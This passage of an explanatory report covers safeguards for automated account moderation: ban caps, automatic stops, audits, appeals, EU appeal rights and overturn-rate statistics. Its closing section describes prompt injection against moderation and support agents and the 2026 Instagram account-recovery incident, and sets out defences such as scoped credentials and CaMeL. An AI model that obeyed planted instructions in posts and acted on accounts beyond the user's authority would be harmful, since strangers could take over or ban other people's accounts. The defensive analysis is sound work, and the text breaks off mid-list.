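Discord said it was working on safeguards so that such a failure "can't quietly happen again", according to Gamereactor's *Discord unbans around 200 users affected by a bug*. An automatic stop suspends a system's power to act when a monitored figure leaves its normal range. Several figures are worth monitoring:

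- The number of bans per hour, counted separately for each rule and detector. A jump suggests a fault or an attack, and a fall to zero suggests that the detector has stopped working.
- The share of checked accounts that the detector flags. Unlike the number of bans, it need not rise just because the service has more users.
- The share of proposed bans that reviewers reject. This can reveal a problem within hours, whereas the overturn rate on appeal may take days or weeks to move.
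- Records that contradict each other, such as a ban on an account that a reviewer has cleared. One such case is enough to justify a stop.

The AbuseFilter tool in MediaWiki, the software that runs Wikipedia, lets volunteers write rules, called filters, that check each edit and can warn the editor, reject the edit or block the account. Wikimedia's *Code Coverage* page for the tool shows a component that disables a filter's dangerous actions if the filter matches more than a set number of edits and more than a set share of recent ones. By default, the limits are two edits and 5%, and the check covers only filters changed in the last day, as developers explain on Wikimedia Phabricator.

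The developers there consider two edits too few. At the time of their discussion, the software counted edits up to a maximum and then started again from zero, so a few matches soon after a restart could exceed 5% by chance. One contributor had raised the limit to ten on their own wiki. The stop can also fail to trigger when it should, because it applies only to recently changed filters. Most faults probably do follow a change to the filter, but an old filter can start to misfire when people begin to write differently.

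An automatic stop can also fail to end the harmful action. In 2017 a filter on the South Azerbaijani Wikipedia matched 12% of actions, and the software marked it as automatically disabled, but it kept rejecting edits every minute, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Automatically disabled AbuseFilter rule is not really disabled* (2017). When the problem was reported, nobody with fewer than 500 edits had been able to edit the site for almost a month.

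The stop probably worked as its developers intended. According to a later discussion on Wikimedia Phabricator, it switches off actions such as blocking an account, but a filter can still warn people and reject their edits. Rejecting one edit is a mild action, but rejecting every newcomer's edits for weeks keeps newcomers from editing the site. When deciding what to stop, an operator should therefore consider the total harm an action is doing as well as its severity in a single case.

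The later discussion began because someone received a notice about a filter and could not tell whether the software had disabled anything. A useful alert would list the actions that have stopped, the actions still running, and the person who has to respond.

### Random audits

Random audits can find failures too slow to noticeably change any total. Each day, staff re-examine a random sample of bans, including those nobody has appealed. If 2% of bans are wrong and staff audit 100 a day, they have about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98^100) of finding at least one wrong ban on the first day and about a 98% chance within two days.

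If Discord's software was wrongly banning 130 people a day and these made up 2% of all its bans, auditing 100 bans a day would probably have found a wrongful one on the first day. At 15 minutes per case, 100 audits take 25 hours, or about a day's work for three people.

A single mistake does not prove that a system has developed a fault, since every system makes some mistakes. Suppose 1% of bans are normally wrong and a fault doubles that to 2%. An audit of 1,000 bans over ten days would find about 10 mistakes normally and about 20 with the fault. An operator that investigates whenever it finds 17 or more will have a false alarm in about 3% of normal ten-day periods and will detect the fault in about 78% of ten-day periods when it is present. A larger sample would allow both fewer false alarms and fewer missed faults.

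A purely random sample can miss a serious problem in a small group. If bans in one language make up 1% of the total and half of them are wrong, 100 random audits have only about a 39% chance of finding any of those errors. Auditing ten bans in that language has a 99.9% chance of finding at least one. It makes sense to spend part of each day's audits on small languages and rare violations.

### Trial runs and gradual rollout

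An operator can look for faults in a new detector by first running it on real posts without letting it act. The detector records what it would have done, and staff check a sample of those records. The operator can then let it act on a small share of accounts and increase that share in steps.

On 2 July 2019, a trial run caused a 27-minute outage at Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for many websites. An engineer had released a new attack-detection rule in "simulate" mode, which tests a rule on real traffic without blocking anything. The rule contained a badly written search pattern that used up the capacity of Cloudflare's processors worldwide. Graham-Cumming (2019), in *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*, recalls a colleague telling him that the company had lost 80% of its traffic.

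The trial run kept the rule from wrongly blocking traffic, but the rule still had to run on the same machines as everything else. Cloudflare released ordinary software gradually, first to its own employees' traffic, then to a small group of non-paying customers, and later to everyone. Its rules for blocking attacks skipped these steps so that it could respond quickly to new threats, and they spread worldwide within seconds.

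Engineers also struggled to switch the rules off. They decided to do so at 14:02 but didn't manage it until 14:07, because the outage had locked them out of their own control panel. The people who have to stop a moderation system should be able to do so without relying on the system that has failed.

Afterwards Cloudflare began to release attack rules gradually, but other configuration changes still reached the whole network at once. On 18 November 2025, a file that its bot detector used doubled in size, and much of the network failed, as Cloudflare (2025) reported. Some older servers kept running but gave visitors a bot score of zero. Customers whose websites enforced rules based on that score got false positives, according to ilert's *Postmortem Library*, so the faulty file had the same effect as a bad classifier.

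In 2026 Cloudflare finished building a system that releases most configuration changes in steps, monitors the results and reverses a faulty change automatically. If a new file is unreadable, the company's servers keep using the old one. Cloudflare says the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it. The company also built backup ways for staff to get into 18 key services, and more than 200 people practised using them in April.

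In February 2026 a change made as part of the same safety programme caused another outage. According to Cloudflare (2026), the change was meant to replace a risky manual procedure for removing customers' internet addresses with an automatic one.

A trial run in which the detector took no action would have missed Discord's bug, because the software went wrong only when it acted on a flag. A gradual rollout could have exposed the bug, but on 1% of accounts it would have caused only one or two wrong bans a day. To find it, staff would have had to check every ban by hand, which is feasible at that scale but hardly possible once the rollout covers many more accounts.

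Cloudflare sends many changes to non-paying customers first. A social network that copied this would put most of the early mistakes on the users who have the least access to support. Choosing accounts at random is fairer and gives the operator a better idea of how the detector will perform across all accounts.

### Spam waves and other attacks

The main objection to these limits is that attackers can exploit them. If a program is capped at 200 bans an hour, a spammer who registers 10,000 accounts uses up the cap for 50 hours. During that time the program cannot ban anyone else, including people making real threats.

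Attackers can set off an automatic stop too. On a wiki, a vandal could keep making edits that match a new filter until it exceeded its 5% limit and lost its power to block. One participant in the Wikimedia Phabricator discussion suggested counting how many different users a filter affects, so that one person could not shut it down. This would not stop someone with many accounts. If the stop replaces bans with holds, though, an attacker gains much less by causing it.

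For spam waves, an operator can create a separate allowance that does not count towards the ordinary cap. It might permit 5,000 holds an hour, but only on accounts that are less than a day old, have no contacts, messages or money, and have posted the same link as at least 50 others. A named employee would have to open it, and it would close after two hours. At worst, it would put 10,000 nearly empty accounts on hold, which would do far less harm than 1,200 wrongful bans of established users.

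The conditions have to be narrow because attackers will adapt to them. A spammer could use a link that many innocent newcomers are also sharing, such as one to a popular news story, so that the program holds the newcomers too. The spammer could also wait a week before using new accounts, which would then fall under the ordinary cap. But older accounts take longer to prepare, and the operator can still hide their posts.

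People also tend to use emergency routes for routine work. Cloudflare built its fast release process to respond to new threats, but the change that caused the 2019 outage was not an emergency. Graham-Cumming lists this among the causes, and says the company decided to keep immediate worldwide release for active attacks and move other rule changes to the gradual process. A moderation team can enforce the same division by having the action service reject any use of the spam allowance on accounts that don't meet the allowance's conditions.

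## Appeals and restoring accounts

Volume caps and automatic stops limit how many accounts a fault can close, but they do not reopen any. Unless the platform's own checks find the mistake, a wrongly banned user has to appeal. For the appeal to work, the platform must explain the ban, let the user respond, give the case to a reviewer who did not make the first decision, and answer by a deadline. If the user wins, the platform must also undo the ban in every system that acted on it. In recent cases, platforms have failed at each of these steps.

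### Reasons and the user's response

On 24 September 2026, Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost a 20-year-old Facebook account and two Instagram accounts. Meta told her only that her Facebook account "doesn't follow our rules", according to The Canadian Press' *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human* (2026). She had not posted on Facebook for years. She suspects a hacking attempt, because she found a record of suspicious logins from shortly before the ban, and Meta had linked her phone number to someone in India. Without knowing what had caused the ban, she could not tell whether to argue that Meta had misread a post or that someone else had used her account.

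Naming the type of violation may not help much either. When Meta accused Athenia Rodney of sharing child exploitation material, it told her that its technology had detected a violation and taken action. She searched her group's photo archive for anything that might have triggered the software and found nothing, Infobae reports. She remembered only afterwards that Meta had warned her about logins from Seattle and Singapore, although she lives in Atlanta. When Mackenzie Blake, a student facing a similar accusation, asked what she had done, Meta told her it could not say for privacy and security reasons, according to WMAR-2 News' *Locked out of Instagram or Facebook?*.

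Platforms can reasonably keep some details secret, since an abuser who knows exactly what a detector recognises can avoid it next time. But they can tell the user which post was flagged and which rule was applied without revealing the detector's score or threshold. If the post contains an image that is illegal to show, the platform can still give the time of the upload and the device it came from, which is what the owner of a hacked account most needs to know.

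Users also need a way to explain their posts. AARP describes a user who appealed to Instagram by confirming her email address and turning her face from side to side for the camera, and was rejected within minutes. A face scan can help confirm who is appealing, but not whether a post broke a rule. The Oversight Board wants platforms to accept written reasons, and suggests letting users tag their appeals with labels such as "it's satire". Stan McDowall, the photographer who thinks Meta mistook his babysitter search for human exploitation, could have explained in one sentence that he was looking for a babysitter.

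### A new reviewer and a deadline

A rejection within minutes, like the one Ault received, suggests that software made the decision, but a slow rejection does not show that a person did. Camille Hanson waited a week for a rejection that news reports describe as automated, and Meta later admitted that the ban was a mistake. Speed matters less than whether the second review uses anything the first one lacked. The Oversight Board says an appeal against a ban is not effective if the platform runs the same inputs through the same automated process.

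CTV News reports that Meta told Talon Doak, a Calgary DJ, that his appeal would take one or two days, but about 130 days later he had heard nothing more. AARP says that users have 180 days to appeal a suspension. They would benefit if Meta had a deadline too, with a consequence for missing it. A copyright claim on YouTube expires if the claimant does not answer a dispute within 30 days. Similarly, a ban could become a milder restriction, such as hiding the disputed post, if nobody decides the appeal in time. The platform would need an exception for dangerous users, such as those whose threats a reviewer has already confirmed.

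### Undoing the ban everywhere

A ban can close linked accounts, add a strike, block a phone number and start a countdown to deleting the user's files. Reopening one account may not undo any of these effects. Discord's reviewers cleared some users, but their accounts stayed closed because the software could not lift the bans. Meta closed six accounts belonging to Rodney and her businesses, so a full reversal required restoring all six.

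Some restored users are soon banned again. In 2025 the BBC asked Meta about a woman who had lost the Instagram account for her dress shop. Meta reinstated her accounts but suspended her personal one again five minutes later, according to a summary on Slashdot. The most likely explanation for such a quick suspension is that whatever caused the original ban was still in place.

A platform can prevent some repeat bans by recording which post a reviewer cleared and under which rule. The service that closes accounts could then block any new ban based on the same post and rule unless a person approves it, though this would not protect new posts.

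This record would not have helped Roberto Suárez, an influencer whom Meta reinstated and then suspended again over alleged copyright violations, which he denies. According to the New York Times report, the second suspension came a few weeks after the first reversal, although Constantin's summary gives the gap as days. A platform could protect users like him by requiring human approval for any ban in the 90 days after a reversal. Few accounts would be in that period at any time, so the extra work would be small.

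### Help from reporters and officials

Suárez got his account back the second time shortly after the Times asked Meta about five banned accounts, including his. Meta said that it had banned two by mistake, that hackers had used two others to break its child safety rules, and that the fifth ban was justified. It restored both hacked accounts, including Rodney's, but said it had been right to block them. Blocking an account that a hacker is using to share abuse material is reasonable, but Rodney still had to prove she was not responsible, and none of the ordinary channels let her do so.

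Local television stations have had similar results. Both women in the WMAR-2 report regained their accounts after the station contacted Meta. After another station intervened, Meta restored a teenager's account about her dogs with the message "We got this wrong", according to CBS News' *Some Maryland Instagram, Facebook users say Meta A.I. wrongly flags accounts*. These cases show that Meta's appeals process misses some mistakes that the company recognises when it looks again, but they don't show how many.

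New Zealand's business ministry forwarded 457 complaints to Meta in about a year, from roughly 192 people and businesses, but does not know how many accounts Meta restored as a result, FutureFive reports. In Canada, the federal privacy commissioner received 60 complaints from people locked out of their accounts. In late November 2026, Meta signed a compliance letter promising "reasonable efforts" to help people recover hacked or suspended accounts, according to CityNews' *Facebook owner signs undertaking with Canada privacy czar for easier account recovery* (2026). Meta has also made it easier to appeal and will ask for less information. "Reasonable efforts" is a loose standard, but the commissioner can reopen the investigation if Meta breaks its commitments.

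American courts have given banned users little help. Halle St. John, a children's entertainer in Cleveland, sued Meta for $3,500 after it falsely accused her of child exploitation and took more than 100 days to restore her accounts. She lost, even though Meta had admitted the mistake (News 5 Cleveland, *'Nothing you can do!' Woman suing Meta loses in court*). Then on 30 October 2026 the federal Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled against a Canadian news site that accused Meta of breaking their contract by cancelling its account. The court held that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protected Meta (Konnath, 2026, *9th Circ. Backs Meta In Publisher's Appeal Over Account Ban*).

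### Appeal rights under the Digital Services Act

Users in the European Union have a right to an appeal. Three articles of the Digital Services Act cover most of the process.

Article 17 requires a service that suspends or closes an account to give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons by the date the restriction begins. The statement must set out the facts, the rule and why the service believes the user broke it, whether software detected the content or made the decision, and how to challenge it. A notice saying only that an account "doesn't follow our rules" would almost certainly be inadequate. The requirement does not apply to deceptive commercial content posted in large volumes, such as spam.

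Article 20 gives users at least six months to file an internal complaint, free of charge. The platform must decide in a timely and non-arbitrary way, and must reverse a wrong decision without undue delay. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, which the platform may not take "solely on the basis of automated means". Software may therefore ban a user on its own, subject to other laws, but may not reject the user's complaint on its own. The article does not specify how much the supervising staff must do in each case. A platform might argue that checking a sample is enough, but a rejection that nobody looked at would be hard to reconcile with the rule against solely automated decisions.

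Under Article 21, a user can take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The body normally has 90 days to decide. The platform usually pays the fees and must cooperate in good faith, but it does not have to follow the decision. The user can still go to court. Small companies are generally exempt from Articles 20 and 21, but not from Article 17.

*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) cites the European Commission's figures on how people use these rights. In the Act's first two years, users contested about 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal systems, and platforms reversed about 30% of them. The outside bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. If internal complaints were spread evenly over the two years, that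 is about one outside dispute for every 23,000 complaints. People who take a dispute to an outside body probably have stronger cases than average, so the 52% rate cannot be applied to all rejected complaints.

These totals combine bans with removed posts and other restrictions. In 2025, Germany's regulator received more than 2,000 complaints, most commonly about accounts and services being restricted without proper reasons, and opened 26 proceedings, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ваш аккаунт в Instagram могут заблокировать без объяснений*. The complaints suggest that Article 17 has not ended unexplained bans, though complaints alone do not prove that platforms broke the law.

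### What an overturn rate can show

Suppose a platform bans 10,000 accounts, 1,500 of the users appeal, and the platform reverses 600 of the bans. Its overturn rate is 40%, but its error rate across all the bans is probably lower, because innocent users have more reason to appeal than guilty ones.

If every reversal corrected a real mistake, at least 600 of the 10,000 bans (6%) were wrong. The true figure may be much higher, since the platform may have wrongly rejected some of the other 900 appeals, and nobody has checked the 8,500 bans that users did not contest. Assuming all 900 rejections were correct, the error rate is 7.7% if 2% of the uncontested bans were mistakes and 23% if 20% were.

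Agarwal and colleagues at Meta develop this lower bound in a theoretical paper from November 2026. They point out that the bound does not exceed the true error rate even if the people who appeal are not typical. If few innocent users appeal, it will be far below the true rate.

A platform can compare the bound with a limit set in advance. Suppose it promised that no more than 5% of its 10,000 bans would be wrong. That allows 500 mistakes, so 600 reversals show that it broke its promise, unless at least 100 of them (about 17%) were not true corrections. Agarwal and colleagues call this share the break-even value and want platforms to publish it so that readers can judge how secure the finding is. In their example, a platform reverses 47,000 of a million removals against a limit of 3%, and the break-even value is 36.2%. The platform does not have to wait for every appeal, because the first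 30,000 reversals already reach the limit.

The bound depends on several assumptions:

- Each reversal belongs to one of the 10,000 bans and counts only once. If the platform reverses a January ban in March, the reversal counts towards January's bans.
- The second reviewer had the same evidence and applied the same rule as strictly as the first.
- The reversal corrected a mistake, and was not a goodwill gesture or an error by the second reviewer. The platform can allow for some exceptions by discounting a share of the reversals.
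- The platform set its limit before it saw the results, and without basing it on appeals.

Agarwal and colleagues wrote about removed posts, and they list account-level actions among the reversals that may not be true corrections. Reversed bans often fail the condition about evidence, because the owner of a hacked account wins the appeal with evidence that the first decision did not consider. If 150 of the 600 reversals were for hacked accounts, only 450 count, and the bound falls to 4.5%, within the promised limit. But those 150 owners were also innocent, so a platform that applies the method to bans should record why it reversed each one and publish both totals.

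A result within the limit does not show that the bans were accurate. If a platform lets only 400 of the 10,000 users appeal, reversals cannot exceed 4%, however bad its decisions are. The platform can also lower the reversal rate by rejecting more appeals. Agarwal and colleagues therefore want platforms to publish how many decisions users could appeal, and to explain any fall in reversals.

To learn about the uncontested bans, the platform has to audit a random sample of them. If appeals then reveal more mistakes than the audit's upper limit allows, one of the two measurements must be faulty. This would happen if, for example, the audit found that at most 4% of bans were wrong but reversals showed that at least 6% were. An alarm based on this comparison can miss worsening moderation, however, because the audit's upper limit rises when the audit correctly detects more wrong bans. Agarwal and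 colleagues conclude that the comparison tests the measurements, and that testing the moderation requires a limit fixed in advance.

#### Error rates in transparency reports

Article 15 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools. Platforms use the official template to report precision and recall for automatically removed content, and the method used to calculate them. Neither the article nor the template defines accuracy or requires platforms to set an error limit in advance.

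If the platform in the example defined accuracy as the share of decisions it did not reverse, it would report 94%. If it had granted only 300 of the same appeals, it would report 97%, but 300 more people would still be banned. According to research that Agarwal and colleagues cite, platforms use labels such as "automation overturn rate", "specific accuracy" and "error rate" for measures that are not equivalent.

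Meta's 2026 precision figures, about 91% and 92%, cover removed content and not bans.

### Should software decide appeals?

The Santa Clara Principles require "sufficiently high confidence" in automated suspensions even if people also review the decisions, so a company cannot use an unreliable detector and rely on appeals to correct its mistakes. A platform whose reversals exceed its own limit could hardly claim high confidence. The same principle requires clear and accessible support for users after a platform acts against their accounts.

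Drawing on these principles, the EFF made eight recommendations in 2026. It wants human moderators to decide appeals promptly, and users to be able to explain the context. Companies should use automation to help moderators, not replace them, and should disclose when they use it. They should audit it for bias, particularly in languages with little training data, and hold outside suppliers to the same standards. They should also publish regular assessments of how their moderation affects human rights. The last two recommendations are that lawmakers avoid laws that effectively require automated moderation, and that they not dictate platforms' design in order to favour or disfavour particular speech. A law requiring an answer to every appeal within an hour could effectively require automation, since few companies could employ enough moderators to meet the deadline.

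The usual argument for automating appeals is that there are too many appeals for people to handle. The European Union's 165 million complaints average about 226,000 a day. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take about 2,400 people across all platforms, working eight-hour shifts. The largest companies could afford their share, though complaints from the rest of the world would add to it. Appeals against bans are only part of the total, so the argument is much stronger for removed posts than for closed accounts.

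Speed is a better argument, because software can check some evidence faster than a person can, and an innocent user who gets an account back in a minute loses almost nothing. Meta had warned Rodney about suspicious logins, for example. A program could look for such warnings in every appeal and check whether the flagged post came from an unfamiliar device. Suzanne Nossel, a member of the Oversight Board, also thinks AI could resolve cases more consistently, but says companies must train, monitor and audit it carefully, according to WRTV's *Meta's Oversight Board raises 'transparency' concerns over disabled accounts*.

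The main risk is that the appeal software will repeat the detector's mistakes. Suppose 1,000 innocent and 1,000 guilty users appeal. Human reviewers judge 90% of cases correctly but take ten days, and each day of waiting does an innocent user 1 unit of harm. A permanent wrongful ban does 190 units of harm, as in the earlier examples. Software answers at once and is also right 90% of the time, except where it shares the detector's faults and always upholds the ban.

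| Who decides | Innocent users who stay banned | Harm to innocent users |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 100 | 28,000 |
| Software that shares none of the detector's faults | 100 | 19,000 |
| Software that shares them in half of the innocent users' cases | 550 | 104,500 |
| The same faulty software, but it may only restore accounts, and people decide the rest | 55 | 15,400 |

In this example, even software with serious faults is useful if it can only restore accounts. It would immediately restore the accounts of 450 innocent users and reduce the appeals that people have to decide from 2,000 to 1,450. It would also let about 90 more guilty users back in than human review alone. If each does 10 units of harm, that adds about 900 units, far less than the reduction in harm to innocent users. In the European Union, staff would still have to supervise the restorations, because Article 20 makes no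 exception for decisions in the user's favour.

The calculation assumes that human reviewers make their mistakes independently of the software, which is likelier if they decide before seeing its verdict.

Faults that the detector and the appeal software share are hard to see in the platform's figures. Agarwal and colleagues note that if the detector, the second review and the audit all misapply a rule in the same way, there will be fewer reversals and the audit will show higher precision. A platform that replaced its human reviewers with a copy of its detector might therefore appear more accurate. It can test for shared faults with past bans that outside evidence has shown to be wrong, such as those that dispute bodies overturned or that Meta reversed after reporters called. If the appeal software upholds most of these bans, it should not have the power to reject an appeal. The platform has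 to keep these cases out of the software's training data, or the software may pass only because it was trained on the answers.

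## Language-model agents that can change accounts

Software that can only restore accounts can still do serious harm if it restores one to the wrong person. In the spring of 2026, an AI-assisted recovery tool at Meta let strangers into thousands of other people's Instagram accounts. The tool relied on an agent, which is a language model that can call tools to make changes as well as write text.

A language model works from a single stream of text. For a moderation agent, the stream contains the operator's instructions, the post under review, perhaps some replies and the author's record, and the results of any tools the agent has already used. To act, the model writes the name of a tool and details such as an account name and a penalty. Ordinary software then runs the tool.

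Much of the text an agent reads comes from the people it judges or serves, and models cannot reliably distinguish text they should assess from instructions they should follow. Prompt injection exploits this by planting instructions in a post or message. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a guide for developers, calls it "a fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs". A hostile post can also make a classifier err, but only by changing its score, and the operator has already decided what happens at each score. The same post can make an agent run a different tool or act on a different account.

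Developers have tried training models to ignore planted instructions, and filtering the instructions out. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although developers had reported that most of them stopped almost all attacks. Newer models may resist better, but a large platform gives attackers many attempts. If a planted instruction works once in 1,000 tries, someone who posts 10,000 variants can expect about ten successes. An operator therefore has to assume that the model will sometimes make the wrong decision, and limit what that decision can do.

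### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy described an older version of the problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A company ran a compiler, a program that translates code, and let users name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in a system directory that held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. When one user gave the name of the billing file, the operating system let the compiler overwrite it, because the compiler had permission to change that file even though the user did not.

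A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Hardy's compiler did what its programmers had written, and nobody broke into it. The operating system checked whether the compiler was allowed to write to the file, when it should have checked whether the user was. Hardy's remedy was to have users pass the compiler a file's name together with their own right to write to it, since they could not pass on a right they did not have.

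A support agent can change any customer's account, and it takes instructions from whoever is typing. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, describes agents that follow planted instructions with the privileges of the user they serve. A platform's support or moderation agent can be more dangerous because it may act with the platform's privileges, which cover every user.

### The Instagram account recovery incident

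Meta began rolling out its AI support assistant worldwide in March 2026. The assistant can reset passwords, and Meta said it typically responds in under five seconds. Meta's *Customer support* page adds that the assistant can change contact information, and that help for logged-out users started with selected cases in the United States and Canada.

Logged-out users are the difficult group because the platform has not yet verified who they are. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general dated 5 June, describes a recovery tool for these users called High Touch Support. A user could ask it to email a link for resetting a password. The tool should have refused if the address the user supplied differed from the one on the account. Because of a bug, it did not check this properly, and it sent links to addresses that had no connection with the accounts. The recipient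 could then set a new password and, if the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication (a second login step, such as a code sent to a phone), log in.

Meta discovered the flaw on 31 May. Its filing in Maine dates the incident to 17 April and puts the number of accounts at 20,225, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta’s AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts*. The incident may have begun earlier. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) cites a report that Telegram users had been discussing the vulnerability since March.

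The intruders could see private messages, phone numbers, birth dates and linked services, though Meta says it does not know what they viewed. They posted pro-Iranian material from the Obama White House's account, which had been dormant since 2017, and from a senior Space Force official's account. They also took short usernames. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that some of the hackers claimed the names they had seized were worth more than half a million dollars in total.

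#### 20,225 accounts or 34,000

Four days after Meta's letter became public, the New York Times published a higher figure. *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) cites internal Meta documents that list roughly 34,000 affected accounts. Of these, hackers breached about 20,000 and changed the usernames of more than 3,500.

The two totals probably count different things. Meta's letter defines an affected user as someone whose password the tool had reset, who had no two-factor protection, and whose account an intruder had probably entered. This definition fits the 20,000 breached accounts in the internal documents. In most of the other 14,000 cases, the attackers presumably triggered a reset but could not get in. Meta says that even the 20,225 figure is an upper bound, because some of those logins may have come from the accounts' real owners.

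The 20,225 accounts average out to about 460 a day over the 44 days, but the daily numbers probably varied a lot, since instructions began circulating widely on Telegram at the end of May. Meta could have caught the fault earlier by counting reset links sent to an address not on the account. By Meta's own description of how the tool should have worked, it should not have sent any.

#### Did the chatbot fail?

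Meta blames conventional software. Its letter says that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and that the bug was in "a separate code path". Its spokesman, Andy Stone, told the Times that some internal back-end checks had failed and that the AI agent was not the cause.

Many reports blamed the chatbot. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, which broke the story, said the case showed the extreme risk of handing support to an AI. Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, reported that hackers repeatedly tricked the bot. The article also quoted Meta's explanation. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that bots are as open to persuasion as human support staff.

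If Meta's explanation is right, an ordinary request was enough, with no need to manipulate the model. A web form that lacked the same comparison would have sent out the same links. The incident is then good evidence of how much damage a confused deputy can do, but it does little to show that language models are easily manipulated. Outsiders cannot confirm the explanation because Meta has not published the code.

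Meta's defence also leaves its design open to criticism. If the tool worked as intended, Meta designed it to accept an email address from a stranger and pass it on, so the safety of every account without a second login step depended on one comparison. The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta’s own AI chatbot* claims that a human agent would have verified the caller first. Criminals also talk human staff into resetting accounts, so the claim is doubtful as a general rule. But an employee who received dozens of such requests in a shift might have become suspicious and told a supervisor.

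#### Two-factor protection

The evidence suggests that the attack did not bypass two-factor authentication, although The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* said that the attack bypassed it entirely. Meta said in its letter that a new password was not enough to get into an account with a second login step. The hackers who released a video of the attack said the same, according to Krebs on Security, and they had no reason to make Meta look good. On 10 June, Engadget corrected its article to say that attackers had triggered password resets on protected accounts but had not taken them over.

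The confusion may have arisen because the tool did send reset links for protected accounts. The second step is a fixed check that the agent could not waive, and it still worked when the email check failed.

#### Meta's fixes

On the day it found the flaw, Meta disabled the tool and cancelled every outstanding reset link issued through the faulty route. It then required a security check on every potentially affected account before anyone could use it, and told the owners to choose new passwords. It promised to repair the email comparison before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery systems on its other platforms.

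Meta's response was narrower in the internal documents. According to Isaac and Tan, the company decided to pause one experiment, a password-recovery chat on Instagram, and to "leave all products on". This need not contradict the letter, because the paused experiment may be the tool that Meta told the states it had disabled. But the company kept its other AI support products running while it looked for similar flaws in them.

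Switching off all of these agents would also have hurt people, because hacked users like Athenia Rodney need some tool that can reset a password. Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) says that AI helped raise the success rate of recovering hacked accounts in the United States and Canada by more than 30% in relative terms that year. Meta does not give the starting rate. If it was 40%, at least 12 more of every 100 hacked users got their accounts back.

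### Too much agency

OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, calls this kind of design "excessive agency". It is the sixth entry in the group's 2025 list for language-model applications, and it means that a system can take damaging actions when its model produces a wrong or manipulated output, whatever the cause. OWASP traces the problem to excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy.

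All of these causes apply to Meta's recovery tool. It could send a link to any address, though it only needed to send links to the address on file (functionality). It could do this for any account, including those of people who had not asked for help (permissions), and it did so without a further check that worked (autonomy). A company can correct each of these problems even if the model remains as easy to fool. OpenAI similarly tells businesses that deploy agents that authorisation controls must stay effective even when an agent is mistaken or misaligned.

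#### Fixed checks outside the model

The simplest way to fix a password-reset tool is to stop it from accepting an email address from the model. The model would supply only a username, and the server would send the link to the address registered for that account. Even if an attacker used the model to send reset links, they would all go to the account's owner. The software would not need to compare a supplied address with the registered one, so developers could not omit that check or later break it.

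This does not help an owner who has lost access to the registered mailbox, which is a common reason for needing support. The server needs a different fixed rule for that case. The rule might require either a code from a phone number that has been on the account for at least 90 days, or an identity check followed by a two-day wait, during which the server warns every older contact address. The wait delays a genuine owner, but it gives the real owner time to object if the request came from an impostor. The model can explain the steps and collect the documents, but the server determines whether the user has completed them.

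#### Credentials limited to one user

An agent should not hold a credential for all accounts. When a logged-in user opens a chat, the platform can issue a credential that works only for that user's account and expires when the chat ends. If hostile text leads the model to name another account, the server rejects the call. This follows Hardy's remedy, because the agent acts only with the user's authority.

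A logged-out user has not yet shown that they have authority over an account, so an agent acting for them should start with a credential that can only begin an identity check. Once the check succeeds, the server can issue a second credential for that one account.

A moderation agent acts against the user's wishes, so it cannot rely on the user's permissions. The platform can instead issue a separate credential for each case. The credential might apply to one post and its author, allow the agent only to hide the post or propose a suspension, and expire after ten minutes. Even on a service with 100 million accounts, a prompt injection could then affect only one account at a time.

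However, the hostile text may harm a user who didn't write it. A harasser could reply to a victim's post with text that leads the agent to misjudge the post, and the agent's credential would let it act against the victim. The platform could have the agent judge the post once with the replies and once without, and send the case to a person if the verdicts differ. People would then also have to review many honest cases where the replies supply context, such as when a post is a joke between friends.

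#### Separating reading from acting

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) built a stricter permission system, CaMeL, which they describe in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes that other people can edit. CaMeL handles the request in several steps:

1. One model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that says which tools to call and in what order.
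2. A second model reads the notes and extracts the address. It cannot call any tools.
3. Fixed software runs the program and records where each piece of data came from.
4. Before each call, the software applies a written policy, such as whether this document may go to an address taken from those notes.

Instructions planted in the notes cannot add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program did not receive the notes. They could still make the second model return an attacker's address, so the software tracks where the data came from and checks the policy.

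CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo with provable security, while an undefended system completed 84%. AgentDojo is a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks that includes planted attacks. The security guarantee depends on the quality of the policies, which people have to write.

The original *AgentDojo* paper (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests a lighter system, in which the model chooses the tools for a task before it reads any untrusted text and cannot use any others. This reduced the success rate of attacks from roughly 50% to 7.5%. But in 17% of the test cases, the tools that the task required were also enough to carry out the attack. A moderation agent with the power to ban has the same problem, because banning is both part of its job and what a harasser wants it to do.

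Neither paper tested moderation. CaMeL controls which tools run and on what data, but it does not prevent hostile text from producing a false summary or a wrong verdict. This is a bigger problem for a moderation agent than for an office assistant, which may need only an address from the text it reads. A moderation agent has to judge the text, and the person who wrote it can influence that judgement.

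### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta had published its own answer to prompt injection seven months before it discovered the Instagram flaw. Its Agents Rule of Two, which builds on a similar rule for the Chromium browser, lists three properties:

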